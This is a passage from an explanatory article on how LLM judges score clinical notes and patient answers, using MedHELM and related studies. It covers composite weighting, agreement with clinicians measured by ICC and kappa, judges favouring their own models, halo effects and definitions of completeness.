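Dimensions with equal weights in the formula can still differ in how much they influence the ranking. If every note gets 5 for clarity, clarity adds the same amount to every score and can't affect the ranking. Its nominal weight, the one written into the formula, is still one third, but its effective weight, its share of the variation in the composite score, is zero.

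The usual formula for the effective weight of dimension i is:

share_i = w_i × Cov(X_i, C) / Var(C)

w_i is the nominal weight of dimension i, X_i is the rating on that dimension, and C is the composite score. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose the weights are equal, the dimensions are uncorrelated, and their standard deviations are 0.8 for accuracy, 0.9 for completeness and 0.2 for clarity. The equal weights cancel out, and each share depends only on the variance of that dimension:

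| | Standard deviation | Variance | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.64 | 43% |
| Completeness | 0.9 | 0.81 | 54% |
| Clarity | 0.2 | 0.04 | 3% |

Unequal nominal weights can push the effective weights (each dimension's share of the variation in the combined score) further apart, because the formula squares the nominal weights when the dimensions are uncorrelated. With nominal weights of 0.6 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0.1 for clarity, the effective weights are 76%, 24% and about 0.1%. Effective weights of 60%, 30% and 10% would require nominal weights of about 0.31, 0.19 and 0.50.

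Correlations between the dimensions change these shares. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the shares under equal weights are 42% for accuracy, 49% for completeness and 8% for clarity. Clarity's share nearly triples, although clarity ratings vary no more than before, because it now includes variation that clarity has in common with accuracy and completeness. A share can also be negative, for example if thorough notes tended to be harder to read, so that clarity ratings fell as the composite rose.

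A rating's nominal weight is how much the combined score changes when that rating changes by one point. Under equal weights, a one-point gain in clarity raises the score by a third of a point, however rare such gains are. A rating's effective weight is how much it contributes to the differences in score between texts in a particular collection, so it changes with the collection. Clarity would have a much larger effective weight in a set of badly garbled notes.

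### What counts most in MedHELM

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* reports a mean and a standard deviation for each judge on each dimension. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, the effective weights within each judge's ratings are as follows:

| Judge | Standard deviations (accuracy, completeness, clarity) | Effective weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.65, 0.91, 0.31 | 31%, 62%, 7% |
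| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61, 0.86, 0.22 | 32%, 64%, 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88, 1.20, 0.46 | 32%, 59%, 9% |

For all three judges, completeness has about twice the influence of accuracy, and clarity has very little. If all the correlations were 0.5, completeness would still have the largest share of influence for GPT-4o, at 52%, compared with 34% for accuracy and 14% for clarity. With an equal-weight formula, chance determines whether completeness counts for more than accuracy, although that is a clinical question.

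Clarity has so little influence because its average is close to the top of the scale, so the ratings can't vary much. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings with a mean of m can't have a standard deviation above √[(5 − m)(m − 1)]. Llama 3.3's clarity ratings average 4.97, which limits their standard deviation to about 0.35. They would reach that limit only if less than 1% of them were 1 and the rest were 5. Their actual standard deviation is 0.22.

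GPT-4o's clarity ratings have a mean of 4.89 and a standard deviation of 0.31, as they would if 89% of texts received a 5 and the other 11% a 4. Because the ratings vary so little, clarity can hardly affect the ranking.

The judges also have unequal influence on the average, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings vary more than those of the other two. If the dimensions are uncorrelated and each pair of judges agrees to the same degree, Claude accounts for 41% to 49% of the variation in the jury's score, rather than a third.

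That would help if Claude were the most reliable judge, but a wide spread of ratings can come from noise as well as from careful distinctions. Qian, Sun and colleagues point out in *Who can we trust?* that methods for combining judges typically assume the judges are equally reliable, although their reliability varies a lot between tasks and between the qualities they assess. The paper studies comparisons between texts rather than ratings from 1 to 5. If the same holds for clinical ratings, a jury might need to weight its judges differently for accuracy than for clarity.

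These shares describe variation among individual ratings. The shares may be different for the gap between two systems' average scores. For example, if the systems write equally complete notes on average but one makes more factual errors, accuracy will account for most of that gap.

### Should every dimension have equal influence?

One way to equalize the effective weights is to standardize each dimension by subtracting its average rating and dividing by its standard deviation. Every dimension then varies by the same amount, and the effective weights will be similar unless the correlations between dimensions are very uneven.

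This can make the ranking worse. Using Llama 3.3's figures, compare note B with an ordinary note that gets 4 for everything:

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note B (2, 5, 5) | −3.67 | +1.41 | +0.14 | −0.71 |
| Ordinary note (4, 4, 4) | −0.41 | +0.25 | −4.44 | −1.53 |

Standardizing makes rare ratings count heavily, whether or not they matter to a patient. Llama 3.3 so rarely gives less than 5 for clarity that a 4 lies more than four standard deviations below its average. Losing that one point lowers the standardized score more than note B's dangerous dose does, so note B ranks higher.

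Standardizing is more useful for removing differences between judges. When Bedi and colleagues compare the jury with clinicians, they standardize each rater's composite score, so a lenient rater and a strict one can still agree. This doesn't change the relative weights of the dimensions. Item response models make a more elaborate correction by estimating each judge's leniency together with the quality of the texts.

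### Where weights can come from

When all dimensions count equally, the number of dimensions determines the weight of each. Accuracy counts for a third of the score in MedHELM, the item "accurate" counts for a ninth of a PDQI-9 total, and faithfulness counts for a fifth in CRFM's demonstration rubric. Adding a dimension such as conciseness therefore reduces the nominal weight of accuracy and every other dimension, even if nobody intended that.

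Clinicians can set the weights by dividing 100 points among the dimensions. This takes little effort and lets the weights differ by type of text. Clarity might deserve 10 points in a note for another specialist and 30 in discharge instructions for a patient. But people who assign points in the abstract may not realize how large a loss on one dimension a gain on another can offset. It is safer to also show them pairs of notes, such as notes A and B, and ask which is better. If their weights rank note B first but they disagree, either the weights are wrong or no weighted mean is suitable.

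**Overall judgments.** Another method is to ask clinicians for an overall rating of each text as well as the separate ratings, then use regression to find the weights that best predict the overall rating. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues do something similar in AutoMetrics, a general method for building evaluations from small amounts of human feedback. AutoMetrics generates criteria for a judge model, adds existing measures from a collection of 48, and uses regression to combine them into a score that correlates as closely as possible with people's feedback.

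In the MedHELM comparison, twenty clinicians rated 56 texts on accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the team compared the average of their ratings with the jury's average. Both averages weighted the three dimensions equally, so the comparison can't show whether equal weights are right or which other weights would be better.

A new study would need far more than 56 texts, mainly to estimate the weight for clarity. Suppose the dimensions are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, and the regression's predictions miss the overall ratings by about 0.8 points. With 56 texts, the standard error of the weight would be about 0.13 for accuracy but about 0.53 for clarity, which is too imprecise to tell whether clarity matters a great deal or not at all. Reducing the standard error for clarity to 0.13 would take about 900 texts. If the dimensions were correlated, the estimates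 would be even less precise.

Ordinary regression also produces a weighted mean, so high ratings on some criteria can offset a low rating on another. But a clinician may rate a note 1 overall because of a single dangerous dose, however good the rest is. If few notes in the study contain such errors, the fitted weights can predict most of the overall ratings well and still get those notes badly wrong. A separate pass/fail safety check could catch them.

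**Harm.** Weights can also reflect the damage that an error is likely to do. This changes the value of each rating as well as the weight of each dimension. Suppose the rubric describes every level in terms of harm, and a panel assigns these penalties for accuracy and completeness:

| Rating | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 100 |

Note A's average penalty across the judges is 2.33 for accuracy and 3.67 for completeness, or 6 in total. Notes B and C each get 25. The wrong dose and the missing allergy now count equally, and both count far more than note A's small faults. This approach also doesn't assume that the steps between ratings are equal.

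The penalties are hard to justify. Evidence on how often each kind of documentation error harms patients would help, but a panel will often have to guess. The method also depends on the judge model recognizing which errors are harmful. If it rates a note with a dangerous dose 4, the penalty is only 1 point. Finally, rare severe errors can dominate the average. One note in a hundred with an accuracy rating of 1 adds as much to a system's total penalty as a trivial error in all hundred. Some clinicians would find that about right, but others would want the one severe error to count for much more.

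## How closely do the scores match clinicians' ratings?

Combining ratings into one score does not correct ratings that clinicians would dispute. Bedi and colleagues had 20 clinicians rate 56 texts, of which 31 were visit notes from ACI-Bench and 25 were answers to patients' questions from the MEDIQA benchmark. At least two clinicians rated each text. The team used the ICC on the composite scores to compare the jury with the clinicians, and the clinicians with one another.

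The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, compared with an average of 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. In the preprint, the team concluded that the jury was a valid substitute for clinician raters.

### Notes and answers separately

The results look different when the two kinds of text are separated. The table gives each ICC with its 95% interval:

| | Jury | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Pairs of clinicians |
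|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 texts | 0.47 (0.10–0.69) | 0.36 (0–0.63) | 0.44 (0.05–0.67) | 0.43 (0.30–0.59) |
| Visit notes | 0.31 (0–0.67) | 0.45 (0–0.73) | 0.25 (0–0.64) | 0.46 (0.20–0.95) |
| Patient questions | 0.63 (0.15–0.83) | 0.34 (0–0.71) | 0.67 (0.25–0.85) | 0.52 (0.50–0.53) |

The jury's overall lead comes from the patient questions, where it agreed with clinicians more than they agreed with each other, though slightly less than BERTScore did. On visit notes, it agreed with clinicians less than they agreed with each other, and less than ROUGE-L did. Both of these older measures beat the jury on one benchmark even though their scores barely change when 25 mg becomes 250 mg.

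The intervals overlap too much to establish any of these differences. By a rough calculation, it would take several thousand texts to tell a true difference between 0.47 and 0.43 from chance.

The figures for agreement between clinicians are also unreliable. The team calculated an ICC for every pair of clinicians who shared at least two texts, then averaged the results. If a pair shares only two texts, their ICC depends mostly on whether they happen to rank them in the same order. The interval of 0.50 to 0.53 for patient questions is implausibly narrow for 25 texts, and may mean that very few pairs were averaged.

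### Does the jury beat a clinician?

The claim that the jury beats clinicians has a bigger problem. The team compared the jury's scores with the average of the clinicians' ratings for each text, but compared the clinicians with each other one at a time. An average is easier to agree with because some of the clinicians' individual errors cancel out.

The size of this advantage can be estimated. For two sets of scores a and b, the team's version of the ICC works out as:

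ICC = 4 × Cov(a, b) / [Var(a) + Var(b) + 2 × Cov(a, b)]

The team standardized each clinician's scores to a variance of 1, so an ICC of 0.43 between two clinicians implies a covariance of 0.27. When a third clinician is compared with the average of those two, the covariance is still 0.27, but the variance of the average is only (1 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.635. The ICC rises to 4 × 0.27 / (1 + 0.635 + 0.54) = 0.50, although no clinician's ratings have improved.

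| | Jury against clinicians' average | Pairs of clinicians | One clinician against the average of two others (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 texts | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Visit notes | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Patient questions | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

These estimates assume that all clinicians are equally reliable and make independent errors. On that basis, the jury did slightly worse than a single clinician overall, much worse on visit notes and slightly better on patient questions. But the jury's score is an average of three raters, and three clinicians averaged together would reach about 0.64 against two others.

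A judge model that always gave the average score of a very large group of clinicians could agree with each of them better than they agree with each other. Under the same assumptions, it would reach about 0.78 in this test. That is a better estimate of the upper limit for a judge model than the agreement between clinicians, and the jury's 0.47 is well below it.

### What standardizing hides

Besides leniency, standardizing each rater's scores removes differences in how much of the scale a rater uses. Take four invented notes:

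| | Note A | Note B | Note C | Note D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's composite | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Jury's composite | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The clinician thinks two of the notes are poor, while the jury rates none of them below 4. After standardizing, the two sets of scores are identical and the ICC is 1. Without standardizing, the ICC is 0.56, and a version of the ICC that also counts the constant gap between raters as error gives 0.39. The published 0.47 therefore can't justify a rule such as "a clinician should check every note that scores below 3".

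Bedi and colleagues say their ICC measures "absolute agreement", but the formula they print is ICC(3,k), which statisticians usually read as a measure of consistency because it ignores any constant gap between raters. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* instead uses ICC(2,1) to measure absolute agreement among three physicians. The choice of formula makes little difference to MedHELM's figures, since standardizing had already removed the gaps. But the label "absolute agreement" could lead a reader to think that a 4 from the jury means the same as a 4 from a clinician.

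### The case for the jury

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* acknowledges that 0.47 may look modest. It argues that this matches the agreement between clinicians, whose assessments are subjective, and that the jury considers medical content while the older measures only compare wording. The jury did best on middling texts, rated 3 to 4, where it beat ROUGE-L 62.5% of the time and its correlation with the clinicians was 0.414, against 0.386 for ROUGE-L. Across all the texts, the jury did substantially better than the automated measures in 32–34% of cases and worse in 27–29%. These advantages are small, and with 56 texts in total, any subgroup contains few.

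The team also argues from a comparison of seven juries, which mostly ranked the models in a similar order. Correlations between the juries ranged from 0.54 on NoteExtract to 0.98 on a benchmark of patient instructions, and were 0.83 on ACI-Bench. The juries agreed on both the top and the bottom of the ranking for 11 of the 13 benchmarks, and disagreed about the top on one and the bottom on the other. This is good evidence that the choice among these three judges matters little for the best and worst models. It doesn't show whether the juries agree with clinicians, because the test only compares juries with each other, and they would still agree if all three judges overlooked missing allergies.

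MedHELM ranks models by their average scores over many texts, such as 120 notes in ACI-Bench, so random errors on single notes largely cancel out. An ICC of 0.31 for individual notes could therefore be compatible with a sound ranking of models. However, averaging can't remove errors that consistently favour one model. MedHELM's comparison with clinicians covers only individual texts, while the rare-disease study reported correlations for both individual answers and the average scores of six models.

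### Summaries of patient records

A second group, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), found much closer agreement. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, they tested judge models on summaries of a patient's last three to five visits, written for the doctor about to see the patient. The journal version appeared later that year in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Evaluating clinical AI summaries with large language models as judges*. *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, an account of the study for healthcare managers, recommends using such a judge to help prioritize expert review.

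The judges used the PDSQI-9, a version of the PDQI-9 for summaries written by language models. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how its developers tested it on summaries of real patient records. The PDSQI-9 replaces "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" with an item on citing sources and a yes-or-no item on stigmatizing language. The eight items besides the yes-or-no one use a scale from 1 to 5.

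Seven physicians had rated 200 summaries for that earlier study. Croxford and colleagues used 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing. For each item, they compared the physicians' median rating with the judge's median rating over seven runs. The best judge was o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with five worked examples in its prompt. Its ICC was 0.82 (interval 0.77 to 0.85). Each evaluation took it 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, while the physicians needed about 10 minutes.

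The judge and the physicians still differed systematically, with one side tending to rate higher (p < 0.001), although the median difference was 0. The middle half of the differences ran from 0 to 1. On other measures, the same judge's agreement with the physicians was 0.68 (Krippendorff's alpha) and 0.83 (Gwet's AC2).

Croxford and colleagues also replaced one of the physicians with the judge and found no significant change in the group's ICC. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 6 of the 21 pairs among seven raters include the judge, so even a mediocre judge might not change the ICC much. The test on a second task is more informative. The same model, using a different rubric, reached an ICC of 0.71 on 31 summaries of patients' active diagnoses.

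### Short answers marked right or wrong

MedQADE, a German benchmark from July 2026, includes a fairer comparison between judges and physicians. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five models fill in the blank in questions from medical flashcards. Ten physicians then marked the answers to 200 of the questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. Nine judge models marked the same answers with nearly the same instructions. The answers are only a word or a short term, so marking them is much easier than grading a visit note.

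The team used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Pairs of physicians averaged 0.61. Comparing each physician with the majority verdict of the other nine gave 0.71. The best judge model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the majority of all ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini came next with 0.62.

The kind of baseline that MedHELM used would have put the physicians' score at 0.61, which both of these judges would have beaten, but neither beat the fairer baseline of 0.71. Gemini 3 Flash came close, though the study wasn't designed to show that it was as good as a physician.

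Combining judges didn't help here. The best group of five reached 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, and the team had chosen the group using the same 200 questions.

The judges also rarely signaled uncertainty. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on none of the benchmark's 3,800 questions. A scale from 1 to 5 has no option to abstain, so a 3 given with low confidence looks the same as a confident one.

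### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | Texts | Judge against clinicians | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | 56 notes and answers | ICC 0.47, against the average of two or more | ICC 0.43, in pairs |
| Croxford and colleagues | 40 summaries | ICC 0.82, against the median of seven | ICC 0.87, from the earlier study |
| Philipp and colleagues | Short answers to 200 questions | Kappa 0.69, against the majority of ten | Kappa 0.71, one against nine |

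Part of the gap between 0.47 and 0.82 probably comes from what each team counted as a case. Bedi and colleagues averaged the three dimensions for each text, so each text counted once. Croxford and colleagues appear to have pooled the ratings of all the items, because the interval they report is about as narrow as 320 separate ratings would give (40 summaries times eight items). With 40 cases, the interval would be wider, roughly 0.65 to 0.90.

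Pooling ratings across criteria can raise the ICC a lot. If the physicians and the judge gave every summary a 5 for comprehensibility and a 2 for citing sources, the pooled ICC would be 1, even though the judge's scores would match only the typical rating for each criterion and wouldn't distinguish one summary from another.

The number of clinicians also matters, but it would account for only a small part of the gap. Under the earlier assumptions, comparing MedHELM's jury with the average of seven clinicians instead of two would have given an ICC of about 0.55.

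A third reason is how much the texts differ in quality. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators rated 55 notes. Their ratings of internal consistency matched 87% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet the ICC was 0.06 because nearly every note got the same rating. MedHELM's visit notes may have a similar problem, since even three small open models averaged 4.1 to 4.3 on them. The summaries in the PDSQI-9 study came from GPT-4o and two weaker models, so they probably varied more in quality.

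Clearer instructions may also help. The PDSQI-9 has scoring rules for each item, and MedQADE's instructions include worked examples, such as marking "fat-soluble vitamins" wrong when the answer is vitamin K. MedHELM, by contrast, labels only the two ends of its scale. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four defined categories and agreed with physicians 93% of the time (kappa 0.85). *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* also reports close agreement between physicians and a jury that only checked summaries for particular facts. But these tasks are narrower than rating completeness from 1 to 5, and none of the studies tested the same judge on the same texts with and without detailed instructions.

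Agreement depends heavily on the judge model. On the PDSQI-9 summaries, the small model Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.33, or 0.56 after further training. In MedQADE, the weakest judge had a kappa of 0.33. Judges newer than MedHELM's might do better on its 56 texts, but they would need testing on each kind of text. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* covers six open-weight judges on German summaries, discharge summaries and patient letters. Replacing the experts with these judges changed 57% of the categories assigned to single texts and reversed the winner in 42% of comparisons between two texts.

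### Judges that grade their own models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output more favourably than it deserves. MedHELM ranks its three judges and three other models from the same companies: GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the ranked models, only DeepSeek R1 and the two Gemini models come from companies with no model on the jury.

A judge's small bias toward its own notes could change the ranking. On the note-writing benchmarks, which the jury grades, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 0.82 and GPT-4o averages 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. If GPT-4o rated its own notes 0.3 points too high on the scale from 1 to 5, its jury score would rise by 0.1 points, or 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o would overtake Claude. But there is no sign of a bias large enough to put the judges in first place. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini share that position, and Llama 3.3, which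 is on the jury, comes second to last.

Philipp and colleagues measured this bias directly. Five of their nine judges had also answered the questions. For each of these answers, the team compared the judge's verdict on its own work with the average verdict of judges from other model families. Four of the five marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than the other judges did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct 4 points less often.

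The bias often extended to other models from the judge's own family. In five of six comparisons, the judge was more generous to such a model than judges from other families were, by 4 to 12 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 6 points harsher on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Favouritism may not fully explain these figures. A judge that scores every model generously will also score itself generously, and the team didn't subtract each judge's leniency towards unrelated models. A judge may also miss errors that it makes itself. If a model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may write that in its answer and then mark the answer correct.

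Croxford and colleagues found no such bias. GPT-4o scored its own summaries at least a point lower than another judge, Mixtral 8x22B, did on 55% of the items. This result has the same weakness, since GPT-4o may be the stricter judge overall.

One remedy is to leave out any judge from the same company as the model being graded. MedHELM would still have two judges for every model, but it would first have to correct for differences in the judges' leniency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the strictest of the three judges, so removing it only when the jury grades Claude models would raise their scores by about 0.1 points, even if it had never favoured them.

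## Do the three ratings measure what their names say?

A judge can match clinicians' composite scores even if its accuracy ratings partly reflect how well a note is written. Well-written notes often contain fewer errors, so the judge's accuracy ratings would usually be right. But it would rate accuracy too high for a well-written note that contains a dangerous dose, and separating accuracy from clarity matters most in such cases.

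### What a judge can check for accuracy

An accuracy rating covers two checks. The first is whether the text agrees with a source, such as the recorded visit. If the doctor says 25 mg and the note lists 250 mg, the judge can compare the two figures. The second is whether a statement is medically true. When a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together, the prompt may contain no source, and the judge then has to rely on what it learned in training.

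*Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a system for running the first check on notes that software writes from recorded visits. Each criterion has its own judge, which assesses one sentence or fact at a time. The judge must quote the relevant passages from the note and the transcript before it gives a verdict, so a clinician can check the verdict by reading two quotations. The judge also receives a list of facts that a model extracted from the transcript, but the transcript takes priority if the two conflict.

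*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) shows how much the second check depends on the judge's own knowledge. GPT-4.1 used a general rubric to grade correct and false answers to medical questions from the MedHallu collection. The score gap came mainly from criteria that need medical knowledge, such as factual accuracy and adherence to guidelines. Completeness and relevance hardly separated the answers. On the hardest questions, the false answers scored higher on general criteria like these because they tended to sound confident.

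Even with a reference answer, a judge model's ratings depend on how well it compares the two texts. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, GPT-4's scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.76 when it had reference answers. Four open models that were also given reference answers reached only 0.51 to 0.61.

Rubrics also differ on what counts as inaccurate. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye-care questions, counts an answer as accurate if it contains nothing clinically wrong and doesn't contradict the reference, even if it leaves details out. This keeps accuracy separate from completeness, but it also means that an answer saying only "Ask your doctor" would count as fully accurate.

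Another choice is how much one error should count. Under one of the scoring methods in *CQA-Eval* (2025), an answer fails on correctness if any sentence is incorrect, but passes on relevance if any sentence is relevant.

Judge models can rate accuracy too generously. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* compared one of the better judges, gpt-oss-120b, with clinicians on German hospital texts. The judge rated accuracy 0.66 points higher than the clinicians did on summaries of reports and 0.56 points higher on summaries of nursing records. In a separate task, judges looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. The best judge missed 10% of the errors that clinicians considered major or critical but raised many false alarms, and the worst missed 87%.

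### Clear to whom?

Shorthand that is clear to a nurse can baffle a patient, so a clarity rating means little until the rubric names a reader.

*Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* presents 12 items chosen for the people who receive the summary, and it separates language and clarity from both medical content and structure. *CLExEval* (2026), a framework for grading clinical reasoning, groups clarity with coherent structure and professional presentation. This grouping suits a colleague better than a patient, who may find a professional text hard to follow.

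A prompt can also give the judge a reader's role. In *Use of Commercially Available Large Language Models to Generate Information Leaflets*, GPT-4o rated leaflets about the after-effects of intensive care twice, first as an emergency doctor and then as a patient's relative. The role may change which features of a leaflet affect its ratings. But a model playing a relative can still interpret the abbreviations, so its ratings may not reflect what would confuse a real relative.

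Judges and clinicians can also disagree about clarity for a professional reader. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) had two clinical experts and three judge models rate short written cases. The experts' average clarity rating was 2.88 when the model writing the case had a full structured specification and 2.30 when it had none. The judge models didn't show the same strong preference for cases written from the full specification. The paper attributes this to the judges giving high ratings to simple, fluent prose, even where experts find it less clinically meaningful.

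Clinicians may not provide a reliable standard either. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, the ICC among clinicians was −0.18 for clarity and 0.02 for completeness. These values may be low partly because the answers were similar in quality, since 79% of the clarity ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". A judge model can't show much agreement with ratings like these, regardless of what it measures.

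### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when one good quality, or a good overall impression, raises the ratings of other qualities. A judge model might give a note a higher accuracy rating because its headings are tidy. The effect also works in reverse, as when a clumsily written note gets a low accuracy rating even though every fact in it is right.

Correlated ratings alone don't prove a halo, because careful writers may produce notes that are both accurate and clear. The question is how much correlation remains after allowing for real quality. Suppose a judge's accuracy and clarity ratings have a correlation of 0.6, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with the notes' true overall quality. Quality alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The correlation that remains is:

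(0.60 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.22

Nobody knows a text's true quality, so researchers estimate it with a statistical model. The part of a rating that this estimate doesn't explain therefore depends on the statistical model as well as on the judge.

The most thorough study of this kind, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), had 12 judges rate 977 Portuguese school essays on five skills. The raw correlations between the judges' ratings of different skills ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. The average correlation was 0.26 after adjusting for essay quality, judge severity and skill difficulty.

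Trained human raters also show a halo. On two sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found median remaining correlations of 0.19 and 0.37 for the judges. The human raters' correlations were higher, at 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. An earlier comparison, which used different essays for judges and people, had suggested that the judges' halo was stronger, so Sunkavalli leaves open which group has the stronger halo.

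MedHELM asks for all the ratings in one reply, but the same study provides some evidence that separate calls keep ratings more distinct. When six of the cheaper judges rated each skill in a separate call, the median remaining correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, though one of the six didn't improve. The result may not carry over to clinical notes, but it is a good reason to test separate calls on them.

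A halo distorts ratings most when a text is good in one way and bad in another. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, use such texts in a test called CorrGap. To test accuracy ratings, for example, they would take texts that people rated equally accurate and split them into two groups, one with similar human ratings on the other dimensions and one with very different ones. After doing this at every level of accuracy, they would measure how well the judge's accuracy ratings correlate with people's in each group. CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations, which should be about zero for a judge that ignores the other dimensions.

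On news summaries, three judges that reasoned before rating factual consistency had gaps of 0.12 to 0.22. When the same models used a method that splits a summary into single claims and checks each against the source, the gaps were 0.05 to 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. Checking claims one at a time leaves less room for style to affect the result.

The judge's written reasoning sometimes shows the problem. In one example from Li and Chaturvedi, Llama 3.3 70B, which is also on MedHELM's jury, rated a summary's relevance. Its reasoning included the criticism that the summary was "somewhat disjointed", which is a fault of coherence.

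A clinical text can be strong in one quality and weak in another. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, attending physicians compared accounts of hospital stays drafted by a model with accounts drafted by physicians, after both had been edited. They rated the model's accounts 3 points better for completeness on a ten-point comparison scale, but about 1 point worse for avoiding made-up statements. The total score didn't differ significantly. A judge whose overall impression of a text strongly influences every rating would miss this trade-off.

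The closest medical evidence comes from summaries of research abstracts. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues (2026) had three judges and eight experts rate 80 summaries for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. The judges' ratings correlated almost as strongly with the experts' ratings on other dimensions (0.85 on average) as with their ratings on the same dimension (0.87). Baumgärtel and colleagues conclude that the judges were in effect measuring one overall quality.

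That may be true, but the test was unlikely to show anything else. The experts rated two of the four models that wrote the summaries much higher than the other two on every dimension, so even a judge with no halo effect would have ranked the summaries similarly on each one.

In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, judges preferred a chatbot's replies to patients over clinicians' replies on completeness, correctness, clarity and empathy. This result is similarly ambiguous, because it could reflect a halo effect, a preference for the chatbot's style, or replies that were better in all four ways. Telling these apart would require notes that deliberately combine good and bad qualities, such as an accurate note with its sections scrambled.

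### What counts as complete?

Completeness has the best evidence of the three dimensions, though researchers don't agree on its meaning. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects eight definitions of completeness and related terms from work on medical chatbots. Some compare an answer with a reference, some with the patient's questions, and others with what the patient needs to stay safe. *CLExEval* also penalizes excess, under the name "Completeness vs. Overload".

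Suppose a patient asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" and gets the answer, "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so paracetamol is usually a better choice." The answer doesn't mention that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when combined with some blood pressure tablets.

| What a complete answer has to do | Is this answer complete? |
|---|---|
| Answer every question the patient asked | Yes |
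| Cover the main points of a reference answer | Only if the reference leaves out the kidneys too |
| Leave out nothing whose absence could cause harm | No, if the patient might take ibuprofen anyway |
| Add useful information beyond what is expected | No |
| Cover the key points without irrelevant detail | Yes, unless the kidney risk is a key point |

MedHELM's general definition of completeness is thoroughness in addressing every aspect of the query, which is closest to the first row. A high rating on that definition doesn't mean the answer is safe.

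A text can also cover the expected points and get them wrong. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study from outside medicine in which models covered over two thirds of the items on experts' checklists, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy.

### Can judges recognize an incomplete answer?

DeLucia and colleagues define an incomplete answer as one whose omissions could lead a patient to make an unsafe decision or delay care. They tested judges on two collections of answers to patients' questions.

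- **MedExpert** has 540 answers, five to each of 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians listed the omissions in each answer and graded their severity. Answers with no omissions or only mild ones counted as complete, which left 34% incomplete.
- **HealthBench** supplied 1,281 conversations in which a member of the public asks one question. Each came with a prepared "ideal" answer and a list of criteria from physicians. An answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of the completeness criteria, and 77% of these supposedly ideal answers did not.

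The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM 70B, a Llama model with further medical training. They used three rubrics:

- **A three-point Likert scale**, on which an answer gets 1 for an omission of great clinical significance, 2 for one of little significance and 3 for none.
- **A five-point harm scale** with a description of every level, from missing emergency warnings (1) to advice that also anticipates future problems (5).
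- **A checklist** of criteria for the particular question. Physicians had written these for HealthBench, while the judges wrote their own for MedExpert.

The team also tried longer prompts with worked examples for the two Likert scales. The table gives the AUC without examples, then with them:

| Collection and rubric | Llama 3.3 70B | OpenBioLLM 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, three-point | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.64 → 0.58 |
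| HealthBench, five-point | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| MedExpert, three-point | 0.50 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| MedExpert, five-point | 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.56 → 0.55 |
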